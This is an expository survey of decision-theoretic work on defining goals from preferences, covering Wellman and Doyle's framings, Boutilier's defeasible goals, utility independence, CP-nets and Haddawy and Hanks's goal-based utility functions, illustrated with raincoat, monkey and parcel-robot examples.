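Wellman and Doyle illustrate the problem with three statements: "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "My dog has no fleas". All eight combinations of true and false are possible. The speaker would rather not be out in the rain and would rather her dog had no fleas, all else being equal. She prefers to wear the coat in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. The following utilities fit these preferences.

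| | No fleas | Fleas |
|---|---|---|
| Coat, rain | 7 | 3 |
| No coat, rain | 4 | 0 |
| Coat, no rain | 9 | 5 |
| No coat, no rain | 10 | 6 |

The framing is exact if the three attributes are coat, rain and fleas. Being out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are then both strict goals. Wearing the coat is not a goal, because when it is dry, wearing it is worse than not wearing it (9 is less than 10). Not wearing the coat is not a goal either, because in the rain it is worse than wearing it (4 is less than 7). This seems right for somebody who wants a coat only in the rain.

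The second framing keeps the coat and flea attributes but replaces "rain" with two others, "coat without rain" and "neither coat nor rain". It describes the outcomes as follows, leaving out the fleas, which work as before.

| | Coat | Coat without rain | Neither coat nor rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, rain | yes | no | no |
| No coat, rain | no | no | no |
| Coat, no rain | yes | yes | no |
| No coat, no rain | no | no | yes |

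To test whether wearing the coat is a goal, we need two rows that differ only in the first column. Only the top two rows do, because the bottom two now differ in the other columns as well. The remaining comparisons are 7 with 4 and 3 with 0. The outcome with the coat is better in both, so wearing it is now a strict goal.

If the two extra attributes are instead "coat in the rain" and "rain without a coat", not wearing the coat becomes a strict goal, because only the dry outcomes can be compared. Both framings describe the same eight outcomes with the same utilities, and neither is redundant.

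### Which goals survive a change of framing

Wellman and Doyle prove two propositions about this. The first is that if framing A subsumes framing B, every goal in A is also a goal in B. A subsumes B when any two outcomes with the same residual in B also have the same residual in A, so A allows every comparison that B allows. A goal in A has therefore already passed all the comparisons used to test it in B. The three-attribute framing of the raincoat subsumes the other two, since it allows four comparisons for the coat and they each allow two of those four. The coat also shows that a goal in B need not be a goal in A.

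They conclude that, since exact framings subsume all others, a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. This holds for framings that only remove comparisons, but some framings introduce new ones. The hungry monkey's utilities were 10 for bananas without injury, 3 for bananas with injury, 6 for neither and 0 for injury alone. Suppose we describe its outcomes by whether it has bananas and whether "food and health go together", meaning it is either fed and unhurt or unfed and hurt. All four combinations are possible, so this framing is exact. When food and health go together, we compare 10 with 0, and bananas are better. When they don't, we compare 3 with 6, and bananas are worse. So bananas are not a goal in this framing, although they were a strict goal in the exact framing that used food and injury.

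The same method works for almost any goal. Suppose some failure is a better outcome than some success. We can give these two outcomes the same residual and give every other outcome a residual of its own. The only comparison left is between these two, and the failure is better. So if we allow every framing, a proposition is a goal in all of them only if it meets the demanding definition, which bananas did not meet.

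Their second proposition covers any p for which some framing makes neither p nor not-p a strict goal. For any such p, either p makes no difference to preference in any framing, or one non-redundant framing makes p a strict goal and another makes not-p a strict goal. The coat is an example of the second case. So is the colour of a box, even if the monkey never cares about the colour, because a framing could pair "red box and bananas" with "box of another colour and no bananas".

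### When there is nothing to compare

Suppose each value of the residual determines whether p is true, as it does when the residual already records whether p is true. Then both p and not-p pass the test for a goal, because there are no outcomes to compare. Every proposition is a goal in such a framing, though none is a strict goal. A designer can detect this extreme case because the framing is redundant.

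The second raincoat framing is more troublesome because it tests the coat only in the rain. A robot that knew only that wearing the coat was a strict goal might bring it on a dry day and lower its owner's utility from 10 to 9. This doesn't contradict the definition, since bringing the coat also makes "coat without rain" true, so all else is not equal. But it means that a designer who gives a robot a goal must also give it the framing. Training data has a similar gap when it lacks the cases that would distinguish two candidate goals.

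Gaps in the set of outcomes can also prevent us from deriving a preference that seems obvious. Doyle and Wellman imagine a set of five individuals: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Someone states that taller is better and thinner is better. The short, fat individual is worse on both counts, yet nothing follows about how he compares with the rest, because nobody in the set shares his height or his weight. Adding an imaginary short, trim individual would allow a comparison, because the tall, trim individual would be at least as good as the imaginary one, who would be at least as good as the short, fat one.

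### Whether there is a fact about the agent's goals

If goals depend on framings, two observers could agree about all of somebody's preferences and still disagree about her goals. On Wellman and Doyle's account, the preference ranking belongs to the agent, but the framing need not. "Her goal is to wear the coat" is therefore incomplete without a framing, just as "the shop is on the left" is incomplete without a viewpoint. Once we specify the framing, the statement about her goal is true or false as a matter of fact.

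To say more, we would need a reason to favour some framings over others. Exactness gives the intuitive answer for the raincoat, but the monkey's second framing is exact too. A causal reason is more promising. Putting on a coat doesn't change the weather, so it makes sense to hold the weather fixed when we ask whether the coat is desirable. But putting on a coat on a dry day does change whether "coat without rain" is true. Similarly, giving the monkey bananas changes whether food and health go together, unless we also injure or heal it. By this standard, the coat is not a goal and bananas are. Wellman and Doyle's paper doesn't propose such a standard, and adopting it would make an agent's goals depend on what actions do as well as on what the agent prefers. That seems an acceptable drawback, since without some restriction almost nothing is a goal in every framing.

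### Three repairs

When a proposition such as wearing the coat fails in the natural framing, Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to find a better goal.

The first is to build the qualification into the goal: "if I am out in the rain, I am wearing the coat". This is false only when she is in the rain without a coat. They use it as an attribute together with "if I am wearing the coat, I am out in the rain", rain, and fleas. The first statement can vary by itself only in the rain, where the outcome that makes it true is preferred by 7 to 4 and by 3 to 0. The second can vary by itself only out of the rain, where the outcome that makes it true is preferred by 10 to 9 and by 6 to 5. Both are strict goals, and together they specify what a robot should do in either kind of weather. But a designer cannot defend this framing as exact, because an exact framing pairs each outcome in which a goal is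 true with one in which it is false. The goal must therefore be true in exactly half of the outcomes, and the qualified goal is true in six of the eight.

Another repair, which Wellman and Doyle take from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, is to look for the more fundamental attribute that explains the preference. The speaker wants the coat in the rain because she wants to be dry. If the coat always keeps her dry, she is dry in the same six outcomes in which the qualified goal is true, so the two goals are the same proposition in this example. They differ if there are other ways to stay dry or if the coat can leak. A robot that knows she wants to be dry can offer an umbrella, but a robot that has only the rule about coats can't. Wanting to be dry doesn't explain why she leaves the coat off in good weather, so the designer also needs an attribute for the nuisance of wearing it.

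Finally, the designer can make the goal conditional by considering only some of the outcomes. If we keep only the four outcomes in the rain, coat and fleas form an exact framing, and wearing the coat is a strict goal. Many later researchers took this approach. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) gives the example of preferring red wine to white if the main course is meat, all else being equal. *CP-nets* (2011) uses such conditional statements to represent preferences compactly in networks, which could record the monkey's exception for leopards.

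We have to choose conditions with care, because it is easy to find one that yields a goal. Doyle and Wellman prove that if p is not a goal, then not-p is a strict goal under some condition. The condition only has to be narrow enough to leave a single pair of outcomes in which the not-p outcome is better. Conditional goals are therefore no less selective than odd framings, but their conditions make explicit which cases are left out. A planner that uses conditional goals also has to find out whether their conditions hold.

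### Deciding what counts as otherwise equal

The difficulty is older than planning programs. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), von Wright proposed a rule called amplification. As van Benthem and colleagues explain it, "p is better than q" means that, for every other basic statement r, p with r is better than q with r, and p without r is better than q without r. Somebody may prefer her raincoat to her umbrella but prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without boots. Amplification ignores the second preference because only one of the two options includes boots.

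The rule depends on which statements are basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, unlike von Wright's other principles, amplification is absent from many later logics because it cannot be combined with substitution, the ordinary practice of replacing a letter in a logical law with any statement. In the monkey example, if r is "the monkey is hurt", amplification gives the correct result that having bananas is better than not having them, but if r is "food and health go together", it requires a utility of 3 to be higher than a utility of 6.

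Doyle and Wellman responded in 1994 by starting from a definition of when other things are equal. Their definition, contextual equivalence, sorts outcomes into groups according to the propositions being compared. Outcomes in the same group count as equal in all other respects. A proposition p is a goal if, within each group, every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome without it.

In the raincoat example, we could group outcomes that share the same weather and state of the dog. This gives four pairs, and wearing the coat again fails the test in dry weather. If we grouped by weather alone, it would fail even in the rain, because wearing the coat with a flea-ridden dog (3) is worse than going without it when the dog is well (4). Larger groups make the test harder to pass. If all outcomes are in one group, the test becomes the demanding definition. If each outcome is in its own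 group, every proposition passes because there is nothing to compare. A useful notion of "all else being equal" has to lie between these two extremes.

This theory is more flexible than framings because the grouping can change with the question, so the designer does not need one list of attributes that suits every comparison. But somebody still has to supply the groups, and the general definition does not determine which groups are right. The later logic by van Benthem and colleagues also divides the possibilities into classes and ignores comparisons between members of different classes.

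Hansson, in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), derives preferences between propositions from a set of alternatives. Each alternative must settle every statement that any of the others settles, but it need not describe a whole world, so a choice about raincoats can leave out the lottery. According to the review of the paper, he then adds a function that selects which pairs of alternatives are relevant to a comparison, and suggests that similarity could guide the selection. This fits his remark about round and square tables, which concerned only tables that did not differ "significantly" in other ways. Similarity might also provide a comparison for the short, fat individual, who has no exact match.

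Hansson also avoids the odd ties that the logic of relative desire produces when one proposition implies the other, as "fed and unhurt" implies "fed". He compares the first proposition with the case where the second is true but the first is false, which here is "fed and hurt". For the monkey, the values are 10 and 3, so "fed and unhurt" is better than "fed", as we would expect.

### Boutilier's best outcomes

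All of these theories compare outcomes that match in some respect. Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* argues against this that very few realistic goals win every such comparison. Even a rule against killing usually has an exception for self-defence. A designer could make each goal conditional on the absence of all its exceptions, but the statements would be long and unnatural.

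Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, gives an agent two rankings of outcomes, by how good they are and by how normal they are. When the agent knows or can infer by default everything relevant that it cannot control, its goals follow in four steps.

1. Start with what the agent knows, and add whatever is true in all the most normal outcomes that fit this knowledge.
2. Keep only the conclusions that the agent cannot influence.
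3. Find the best outcomes in which those conclusions are true.
4. A statement is a goal if the agent can control it and it is true in all of those best outcomes.

Suppose the speaker has to go out, controls only whether she wears the coat, and knows that her dog has no fleas. The sky is cloudy, and clouds normally bring rain. The best outcome in the rain is the one with the coat (7 against 4), so wearing it is a goal. If she learns that it will stay dry, the best outcome is the one without the coat (10 against 9), and leaving it at home becomes the goal. Step 2 matters because she may already have the coat on. If the theory kept that fact fixed, every outcome left to compare would include the coat, and wearing it would be a goal even in dry weather.

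This account gives a definite answer in each kind of weather without needing a notion of "otherwise equal". It also ignores remote exceptions, so bananas can be a goal for the monkey as long as leopards are abnormal. But the choice of description still matters at step 2, because Boutilier assumes that changing one controllable basic statement leaves all the others unchanged. This is true of "coat" and "rain" but false of "coat" and "coat without rain", so the designer again has to choose statements that match the effects of actions.

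Conclusions also become less stable. If wearing the coat in the rain is better all else being equal, it is also better on a rainy Tuesday. But if we know only that the best rainy outcomes include the coat, the best outcomes on a rainy Tuesday might not include it. Boutilier must therefore also assume that outcomes are as good as the stated preferences allow, so that irrelevant facts such as the day of the week don't block a goal.

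A more serious loss is that the method ignores risk. In Boutilier's example, someone can save five minutes by running across a freeway, and people who do so normally arrive safely. The method assumes a safe crossing and therefore recommends running, without weighing the small chance of death against the time saved. The raincoat example has the same problem with lower stakes. Suppose the designer treats dry weather as normal when the chance of rain is 0.3. Leaving the coat at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, while wearing it has 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4. Wearing it is better, but the method makes leaving it at home the goal.

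Boutilier gives a condition that guarantees the recommended action is at least as good as any other. The condition is (1 − ε)δ ≥ εΔ, where ε is the chance that the default conclusions are false, δ is the smallest gap between two levels of utility, and Δ is the whole range of utility. With utilities of 10, 9, 7 and 4, δ is 1 and Δ is 6, so the condition holds if the chance of rain is at most 1/7. This is stricter than necessary, because leaving the coat at home is the better choice until the chance of rain reaches 1/4.

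If neither rain nor dry weather is normal, the four steps are not enough. An agent looking for the best outcome would leave the coat at home and hope for 10. Boutilier calls this an optimistic strategy and contrasts it with a cautious one, which compares the worst outcome of each action. The worst is 7 with the coat and 4 without it, so the cautious agent wears the coat. The two rankings don't determine which strategy to use, so the designer has to choose.

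A goal in Boutilier's sense may also be worth achieving only together with another. If the household that wants to exchange its fridge can control both delivery and removal, then both are goals, because both happen in the best outcome. Neither was a goal on the all-else-equal definition. If the household learns that removal is impossible, delivery stops being a goal under Boutilier's method, but until then the household could accept delivery and be left with two fridges. Boutilier grants that all-else-equal goals are safer in this respect.

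## From a set of goals to a choice of action

An agent with a list of goals still has to decide what to do. Wellman and Doyle derive goals from a preference order, so they also ask how much of that order someone could recover from the goals alone.

### Ranking outcomes by the goals they meet

Take a framing with one attribute for each goal and a residual for everything else. Wellman and Doyle call outcome X goal-preferred to outcome Y when both of these conditions hold:

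- X and Y have the same residual.
- X meets every goal that Y meets.

X is then at least as good as Y, though not necessarily better. The residuals have to match because the agent may have any preferences about matters its goals don't mention.

Suppose the parcel robot has three goals: the parcel arrives, the battery ends full and the floor stays clean. If the framing is exact, each value of the residual allows eight outcomes, which form 28 pairs. The outcome that meets all three goals ranks above the other seven. Each of the three outcomes that meet two goals ranks above three others, and each of the three that meet one goal ranks above the outcome that meets none. This gives 7 + 9 + 3 = 19 ranked pairs.

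In the remaining nine pairs, each outcome meets a goal that the other misses. In six of these pairs, both outcomes meet the same number of goals, such as only a delivered parcel and only a full battery. In the other three, one outcome meets one goal and the other meets two, such as only a delivered parcel and a full battery with a clean floor.

The share of pairs that the goals rank shrinks as the number of goals grows. With ten goals, each residual has 523,776 pairs of outcomes, and the goals rank only about 11% of them. Outcomes with different residuals are never ranked against each other, so even with three goals, a residual with two possible values lowers the ranked share from 68% to 32%.

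Wellman and Doyle show that no method could infer more preferences from the goals than this ranking does. In an exact framing, X is goal-preferred to Y if and only if X ≽ Y in every preference order that has these propositions as goals. If X is goal-preferred to Y, you can get from Y to X by making the missing goals true one at a time. Each change achieves one more goal with all else fixed, so it never makes the outcome worse, and exactness guarantees that every outcome along the way is possible. If X is not goal-preferred to Y, either Y meets a goal that X does not or their residuals differ. An agent that cares more about that goal than about everything else put together would prefer Y, and an agent that cares most about the residual could also prefer Y. Both agents can have exactly the listed goals, so the goals don't imply that X is at least as good as Y.

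The result needs a correction when the framing is not exact. Suppose a shop offers to exchange a household's fridge but won't deliver or remove one separately. No two possible outcomes differ only in delivery or only in removal, so delivery and removal both count as goals by default. The goal-preference ranking therefore puts the exchange above no exchange, even if the household would rather keep its old fridge. To correct this, Wellman and Doyle state the result in terms of an exact completion, which adds the missing combinations as imaginary outcomes and considers preferences over the enlarged set.

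### Why goals alone rarely select a plan

When the robot knows exactly what each plan's outcome will be, it can rank the plans by outcome. One plan is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and leaves the same residual. Real plans seldom leave the same residual, because they differ in how long they take, what they cost and what they wear out. A designer could turn some of these factors into goals, for example by adding "the trip takes less than ten minutes", but a longer list of goals leaves a larger share of pairs of plans unranked.

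Uncertainty makes plans even harder to compare. Wellman and Doyle point to stochastic dominance, which ranks one plan at least as high as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits what we know. If we know only the robot's two original goals, this criterion cannot rank the ramp and the corridor. The corridor was much better with the utilities given earlier, but another robot with the same goals might value a delivered parcel at 10 and a full battery at 0.1. The ramp would then be better, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, since it empties the battery, compared with 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 = 5.1 for the corridor, which doesn't.

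As the climbing monkey example showed, pursuing a genuine goal can lower expected utility. Whether it does may depend on how much the agent's other goals matter. Suppose that arriving before noon adds 1 to the robot's utility, arriving undamaged adds 5, and nothing else matters. The robot can travel at its normal speed or hurry.

| | Worth | Chance at normal speed | Chance if it hurries | Change in expected utility |
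|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives before noon | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Arrives undamaged | 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −1.0 |

Hurrying makes punctuality, a strict goal, more than four times as likely, but it lowers expected utility from 4.95 to 4.65. Hurrying would be worthwhile only if avoiding damage mattered less than 3.5 times as much as being on time, and a list of goals doesn't specify their relative importance.

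Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. To get a definite choice in every case, a designer also has to specify how strongly the agent prefers each competing goal and how the goals interact when several are met together.

### What a utility for one feature assumes

Builders of practical planners often supply the missing information by giving each goal a value and subtracting a penalty for each action and each near miss. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, object that these numbers usually lack a precise meaning, so nobody can judge whether they are coherent or would suit another problem. They still want designers to be able to specify objectives piece by piece, because writing a utility function that covers every conceivable result would be impractical in, for example, large-scale military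 transport. They propose that designers write utility functions for single features or small groups of features, and that the planner combine the ones relevant to each decision.

They then require a single feature's own utility function to determine every choice between gambles on that feature when everything else is fixed. These choices must be the same whatever the fixed values are. This property, called utility independence, is stronger than preferential independence, which concerns only how the agent ranks results that are certain. The following utilities show the difference for a robot that can deliver up to two parcels.

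| | No parcels | One parcel | Two parcels | Even chance of none or two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery full | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Battery empty | 0 | 3 | 10 | 5 |

More parcels are better in both rows. But the robot prefers one guaranteed parcel to the gamble when its battery is full (6 against 5), and prefers the gamble when its battery is empty (5 against 3). No utility function for parcels alone could produce both choices.

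If the utilities in the bottom row were −1, 2 and 4, each would be half the figure above it, minus 1. Multiplying utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes a choice between gambles, so the robot would now treat gambles on parcels in the same way in both rows. In general, if attribute x is utility independent of y, the whole utility function has the form

u(x, y) = g(y) · u₁(x) + h(y), with g(y) always positive.

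Here u₁ is the utility function for x alone. The value of y can stretch or shift it, but cannot change its shape.

The condition is easier to meet for a yes-or-no goal. If an agent strictly prefers the goal whatever else is true, it will rank gambles on the goal by their chance of success in every circumstance. A strict goal can still fail the condition, as bananas did for the monkey that could not eat when hurt, because the monkey would care about its chance of getting bananas only while it was unhurt.

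A designer who writes down a utility for one feature in isolation therefore assumes that its value doesn't depend on the other features. That assumption is false for the household with the fridges, because whether it wants the new fridge delivered depends on whether the old one is removed. Any utility assigned to delivery alone would misrepresent the household's preferences, so the designer can only specify them correctly with a joint utility function for delivery and removal.

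### Combining the pieces

The pattern of independences also determines how the separate functions fit together. The original hungry monkey shows the simplest case, since neither of its two strict goals ever leaves it indifferent. If b is 1 when it has bananas and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 when it is unhurt and 0 otherwise, its utility is

u = 3b + 6h + bh.

This reproduces the four utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0. The last term adds the extra unit that bananas are worth when the monkey is unhurt.

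With more attributes, the same pattern gives the multilinear form, which requires each attribute, except perhaps one, to be utility independent of the rest. The designer may need a separate constant for every combination of attributes, so the number of constants can roughly double with each new attribute, reaching about a thousand for ten attributes. The multiplicative form needs only about as many constants as there are attributes, but it requires mutual utility independence, meaning that every group of attributes is utility independent of the others. Haddawy and Hanks also use this kind of independence when they build utility functions from goals.

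Wellman and Doyle avoid checking every group of attributes separately by using a result from W. M. Gorman (1968), which lets a few statements of utility independence imply many others. Suppose two groups overlap, and each is utility independent of everything outside it. Then the same is true, in a slightly weaker sense of independence, of the overlap, of what remains of each group without the overlap, of the two remainders together, and of the two groups combined.

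Their example concerns a single cargo movement with seven attributes: bulk cargo moved, expenses, tardiness, vehicles used, facilities used, crews used and safety. They suppose that the designer has five utility functions:

- one for bulk cargo;
- one for safety;
- one for expenses and tardiness together;
- one for expenses, vehicles, facilities and crews together;
- one for vehicles and facilities together.

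Two of these overlap in expenses. Gorman's result implies that expenses, tardiness and the group of three resources each have their own utility function, although the designer wrote none of them. The planner can derive these functions from the ones it already has and combine everything in a utility tree.

| Part of the tree | What it combines | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Whole outcome | Bulk cargo, safety, and the other five attributes as a group | Multilinear |
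| The other five attributes | Expenses, tardiness, and the three resources as a group | Multiplicative |
| The three resources | Vehicles and facilities as a pair, and crews | Multilinear |

Crews have no utility function of their own. The agent's preferences about vehicles and facilities don't depend on crews, but its preferences about crews may depend on vehicles and facilities, so utility independence can hold in only one direction. Wellman and Doyle chose the attributes and independences as an illustration and don't claim that they hold in real transport planning.

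Any set of utility independences leads to exactly one such tree, and Wellman and Doyle report an algorithm that computes the tree and updates it as the designer adds functions. But the designer must still supply any constants the planner can't derive, and they don't resolve what to do when the functions contradict each other. For example, if the trade-off between expenses and tardiness didn't split into two separate functions, it would be incompatible with the function for expenses and resources. Wellman and Doyle allow that a designer might combine functions even when the independences don't strictly hold, if the effort saved outweighs the likely errors.

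### Drawing the structure of utility as a graph

Researchers had already made probabilities easier to handle by drawing networks that show which variables depend on which. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, did something similar for utility. They thought this would work because utility is often as highly structured as probability.

Their main tool is additive independence, a stronger condition than utility independence. Two attributes are additively independent if the agent's ranking of gambles depends only on the chances of each attribute separately, not on how they occur together. The monkey's preferences don't meet this condition. An even chance of its best or worst outcome gives it a one-half chance of bananas and a one-half chance of being unhurt, and so does an even chance of "bananas but hurt" or "unhurt but no bananas". Additive independence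 would therefore require the monkey to be indifferent between the two gambles, but the first is worth 5 to it and the second is worth 4.5.

In the raincoat example, fleas are additively independent of coat and rain, because a dog without fleas adds 4 to the speaker's utility in every kind of weather, with or without the coat. Her utility is therefore a function of coat and rain, plus 4 if the dog has no fleas. A graph of it would have a line between coat and rain and none to fleas. If she also had boots, their value might depend on the rain but not on the coat. Coat and boots would then be additively independent once we fix the weather, and her utility would be the sum of a function of coat and rain, a function of boots and rain, and the amount for the dog.

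Bacchus and Grove show that such conditional independences always give the utility function this kind of form, which can make expected utility much faster to calculate. The planner needs only the probabilities of small groups of attributes, not of every complete outcome. If twenty yes-or-no attributes formed a chain in which each interacted only with its neighbours, 19 tables of four numbers would replace a table of more than a million. The gain is greatest when the graph for utility resembles the network for probability.

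Bacchus and Grove (1996), in *Utility Independence in a Qualitative Decision Theory*, applied utility independence to decisions that start from comparisons instead of a full set of numbers. Such comparisons are particularly hard to use under uncertainty. "More parcels are better, all else being equal" is true in both rows of the parcel table, but it doesn't settle whether to gamble. If parcels were utility independent of the battery, a designer who learned how the robot ranked a gamble over parcels with a full battery would also know how it ranked that gamble with an empty battery.

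### CP-nets

In a CP-net, the designer ranks the values of each feature given the features that affect that ranking, without using numbers. *CP-nets*, by Craig Boutilier and four co-authors, uses a dinner as its main example and starts from the observation that most users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to provide a utility function.

1. The diner prefers a meat main course to fish.
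2. She prefers fish soup to vegetable soup if the main course is meat, and vegetable soup if it is fish.
3. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

All three preferences apply with everything else held fixed. There are eight possible dinners and 28 pairs, as there were for the robot with three goals, but these preferences rank 27 of the pairs. The only unranked pair is meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. So many pairs are ranked because a conditional preference can link outcomes that unconditional goals leave unrelated. For example, meat with vegetable soup and white wine is better than fish with vegetable soup and white wine, which is better than fish with fish soup and white wine. The last comparison would be reversed if fish soup were an unconditional goal.

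The statements also imply an order of importance. In a smaller version with only soup and wine, where the diner always prefers fish soup, getting the wrong soup is worse than getting the wrong wine. She never states this priority, but it follows because she prefers fish soup with the wine held fixed, even when that wine suits only the other soup.

A program can easily find the best outcome as long as the features don't depend on one another in a circle. It starts with the features that depend on nothing else, gives each its preferred value, and works down the network. This takes time proportional to the number of features, and it still works if somebody fixes a few of them in advance. For example, when a doctor enlarges part of a scan in a medical record, the program can choose the best display for the remaining images and notes.

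But if no available plan can produce the best outcome, the planner has to compare the outcomes it can produce, and may need to determine whether the network implies that one is better than another. Researchers call this a dominance query. To answer it, a program searches for a series of changes that leads from the worse outcome to the better one, where each change alters one feature and improves the outcome. This search is a planning problem in which the worse outcome is the initial state, the better one is the goal, and each permitted improvement is an operator.

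The difficulty depends on the shape of the network. These results are for yes-or-no features, and the results for networks without cycles also assume a limit on how many other features each one can depend on directly.

| Shape of the network | Cost of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Each feature depends directly on at most one other, with no circles | At most proportional to the square of the number of features |
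| No loops, even ignoring the direction of dependence | Polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any network, including those with circles | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves NP-complete problems without taking exponential time in the worst case, and computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are even harder. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that comparing two outcomes in a general CP-net is PSPACE-complete by translating classical planning problems into CP-nets. They also showed that checking whether a general network contradicts itself is equally hard. So a designer who uses preferences to choose between plans may face comparisons as hard as planning.

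A weaker answer is enough for some purposes. An online shop can list products in a plausible order as long as it never places a product above one that the customer's statements imply is better. *CP-nets* shows how to do this quickly for any network without cycles. The list will order some pairs arbitrarily, which matters little in a shop but more for a robot that will act on the first item.

Networks without circles also exclude some ordinary preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, and who, given the wine, wants the dish that matches it. Each choice depends on the other. The designer cannot avoid this circle by recording that she is indifferent between meat and fish with the wine held fixed, because that contradicts her preference for matching. Meat with red would be better than meat with white, which ties with fish with white,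 which is better than fish with red, which ties with meat with red, so meat with red would be better than itself.

*CP-nets* leaves out risk and uncertain results by design. A CP-net could therefore represent both of the parcel robot's original goals without settling whether to take the ramp or the corridor.

### Turning statements into numbers

*Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) converts all-else-equal preference statements into a utility function, so that a program can compare two outcomes by comparing two numbers. The method draws a graph of all combinations of the features that the statements mention, with an arrow from one combination to another whenever the first is better according to a statement. If the statements are consistent, the arrows never form a loop, and the program can give each combination a higher number than any combination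 it points to.

There are many ways to choose these numbers. In one of their examples, outcome 1 is better than 2, outcome 3 is better than 4, and outcome 4 is better than both 5 and 6. No stated preference involves outcome 7. Three of their methods give the following utilities.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of arrows below the outcome | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
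| Number of outcomes below it | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the top, with the best outcomes scoring highest | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three methods respect every stated preference, but outcome 7 ties for worst in the first two rows and for best in the last. This seems serious for a designer, because outcomes that nobody mentions may be ones that nobody thought of, and a program using the last method would rank them as high as anything the user asked for.

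The numbers also only rank outcomes, so they give no sound basis for choosing between gambles. For the parcel robot's two original goals, the first method gives a score of 2 for meeting both, 1 for meeting only one and 0 for meeting neither. The expected score is then 1.5 for the corridor and 0.6 for the ramp. But the goals didn't favour either route, so the corridor's higher score comes from the scoring method.

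The conversion can also be slow. Four statements about four features can put all 16 combinations in a single chain, and the chain doubles in length with each further feature. McGeachie and Doyle point out that a much simpler formula would represent this ranking, but they leave open how hard the general problem is. In *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, they reduce the work by looking for utility-independent features, building separate functions for them, and then searching for a combination of these functions that satisfies the statements. McGeachie later considered what happens when the preferences, features or independences change, and concluded that the ambiguity of the statements can make such changes easier to handle.

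Database researchers still face the same choice between stated comparisons and numbers. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (2025) describes numerical scores as common practice, for example in searches that return a fixed number of top-scoring items. The alternative is to return every item that no other item dominates, where one item dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. For yes-or-no attributes, this is close to Wellman and Doyle's ranking for a single residual, and it leaves the same conflicts unresolved. A score resolves them only because somebody has chosen the weights. The paper cites several recent attempts to combine the two methods and notes that most algorithms for preference queries still work only with numerical attributes.

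## Building goals into the utility function

Haddawy and Hanks ask the designer for the numbers that a list of goals leaves out, then combine them in a formula that gives every outcome a utility.

Haddawy and Hanks have the designer specify goals first, but they still assume that the person the planner serves has preferences over all outcomes and gambles, and the utility function has to represent those preferences. The designer finds the weights by asking this person to choose between gambles, and has to change the list of goals if the choices don't fit it. So the model is compatible with Wellman and Doyle's view that preferences are fundamental. The two approaches differ in what the designer writes down first and in how much the designer has to ask the person.

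### From bounds to weights

The 1990 version kept the yes-or-no goal and only put bounds on how much utility could vary among successes and among failures. If achieving the goal adds 1 to utility and everything else together adds between 0 and e, one plan is certain to be better than another when its probability of success is higher by more than e.

This rule supports Wellman and Doyle's objection that an agent's other concerns can defeat any fixed bounds. Ten minor concerns worth 0.1 each bring e to 1, and then even a plan certain to achieve the goal might be no better than one certain to miss it. A second, equally important goal has the same effect by itself. The bounds are therefore useful mainly to an agent with one dominant goal.

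The later model gives each competing concern its own function, so the designer measures the variation that the bounds only limited. In *Representations for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1992), Haddawy and Hanks developed utility functions for goals with deadlines. In 1993 they added a longer treatment of goals that require something to stay true over time, and the 1998 paper combined the two. Few planning programs used anything this rich. Of the 67 papers in their survey, 55 had simple goals and only eight had extended goals of the kind they propose.

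### What a goal can contain

In the 1998 model, a goal has one part for what the agent should achieve and another for when. For a deadline goal, the two parts combine as follows:

U_G = Σ k_t · u(a_t), over all times t from the deadline to the horizon.

Here a_t is the state at time t of the thing the goal is about, such as the number of tons delivered. The function u gives the value of that state, and k_t is the weight of time t. Haddawy and Hanks use "deadline" unusually, to mean the earliest time at which success counts. Anything achieved earlier counts as if it happened at the deadline. The horizon is the time after which success is worth nothing.

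In one example, a warehouse can receive up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour from 8 a.m. until midnight. Its owner doesn't care what time deliveries come in the morning, but values them less and less after noon. Each hourly point from 8 a.m. to noon has a weight of 0.1, the weight at 1 p.m. is about 0.077, and the weight at midnight is about 0.006. A delivery at 1 p.m. is therefore worth about three quarters of the same delivery at noon, and a delivery at midnight about a sixteenth. With a classical goal, the owner could only have set a deadline and counted any later delivery as a failure.

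A maintenance goal requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. The model divides the interval into stretches of constant temperature, scores each stretch by its temperature and length, and adds the scores. The designer can choose a scoring rule that rewards unbroken success. For example, suppose a stretch in the right range scores the square of its share of the eight hours, and other stretches score nothing. Six hours in one stretch then score 0.56, while two stretches of three hours score a total of 0.28.

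Conditions without a natural scale can also have degrees of success. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of putting block B on top of a red block by noon, where the colour matters less than having B on a block at all. The designer divides the possibilities into non-overlapping cases and gives each a value: 0 if B is not on anything, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 1 if it is on a red block.

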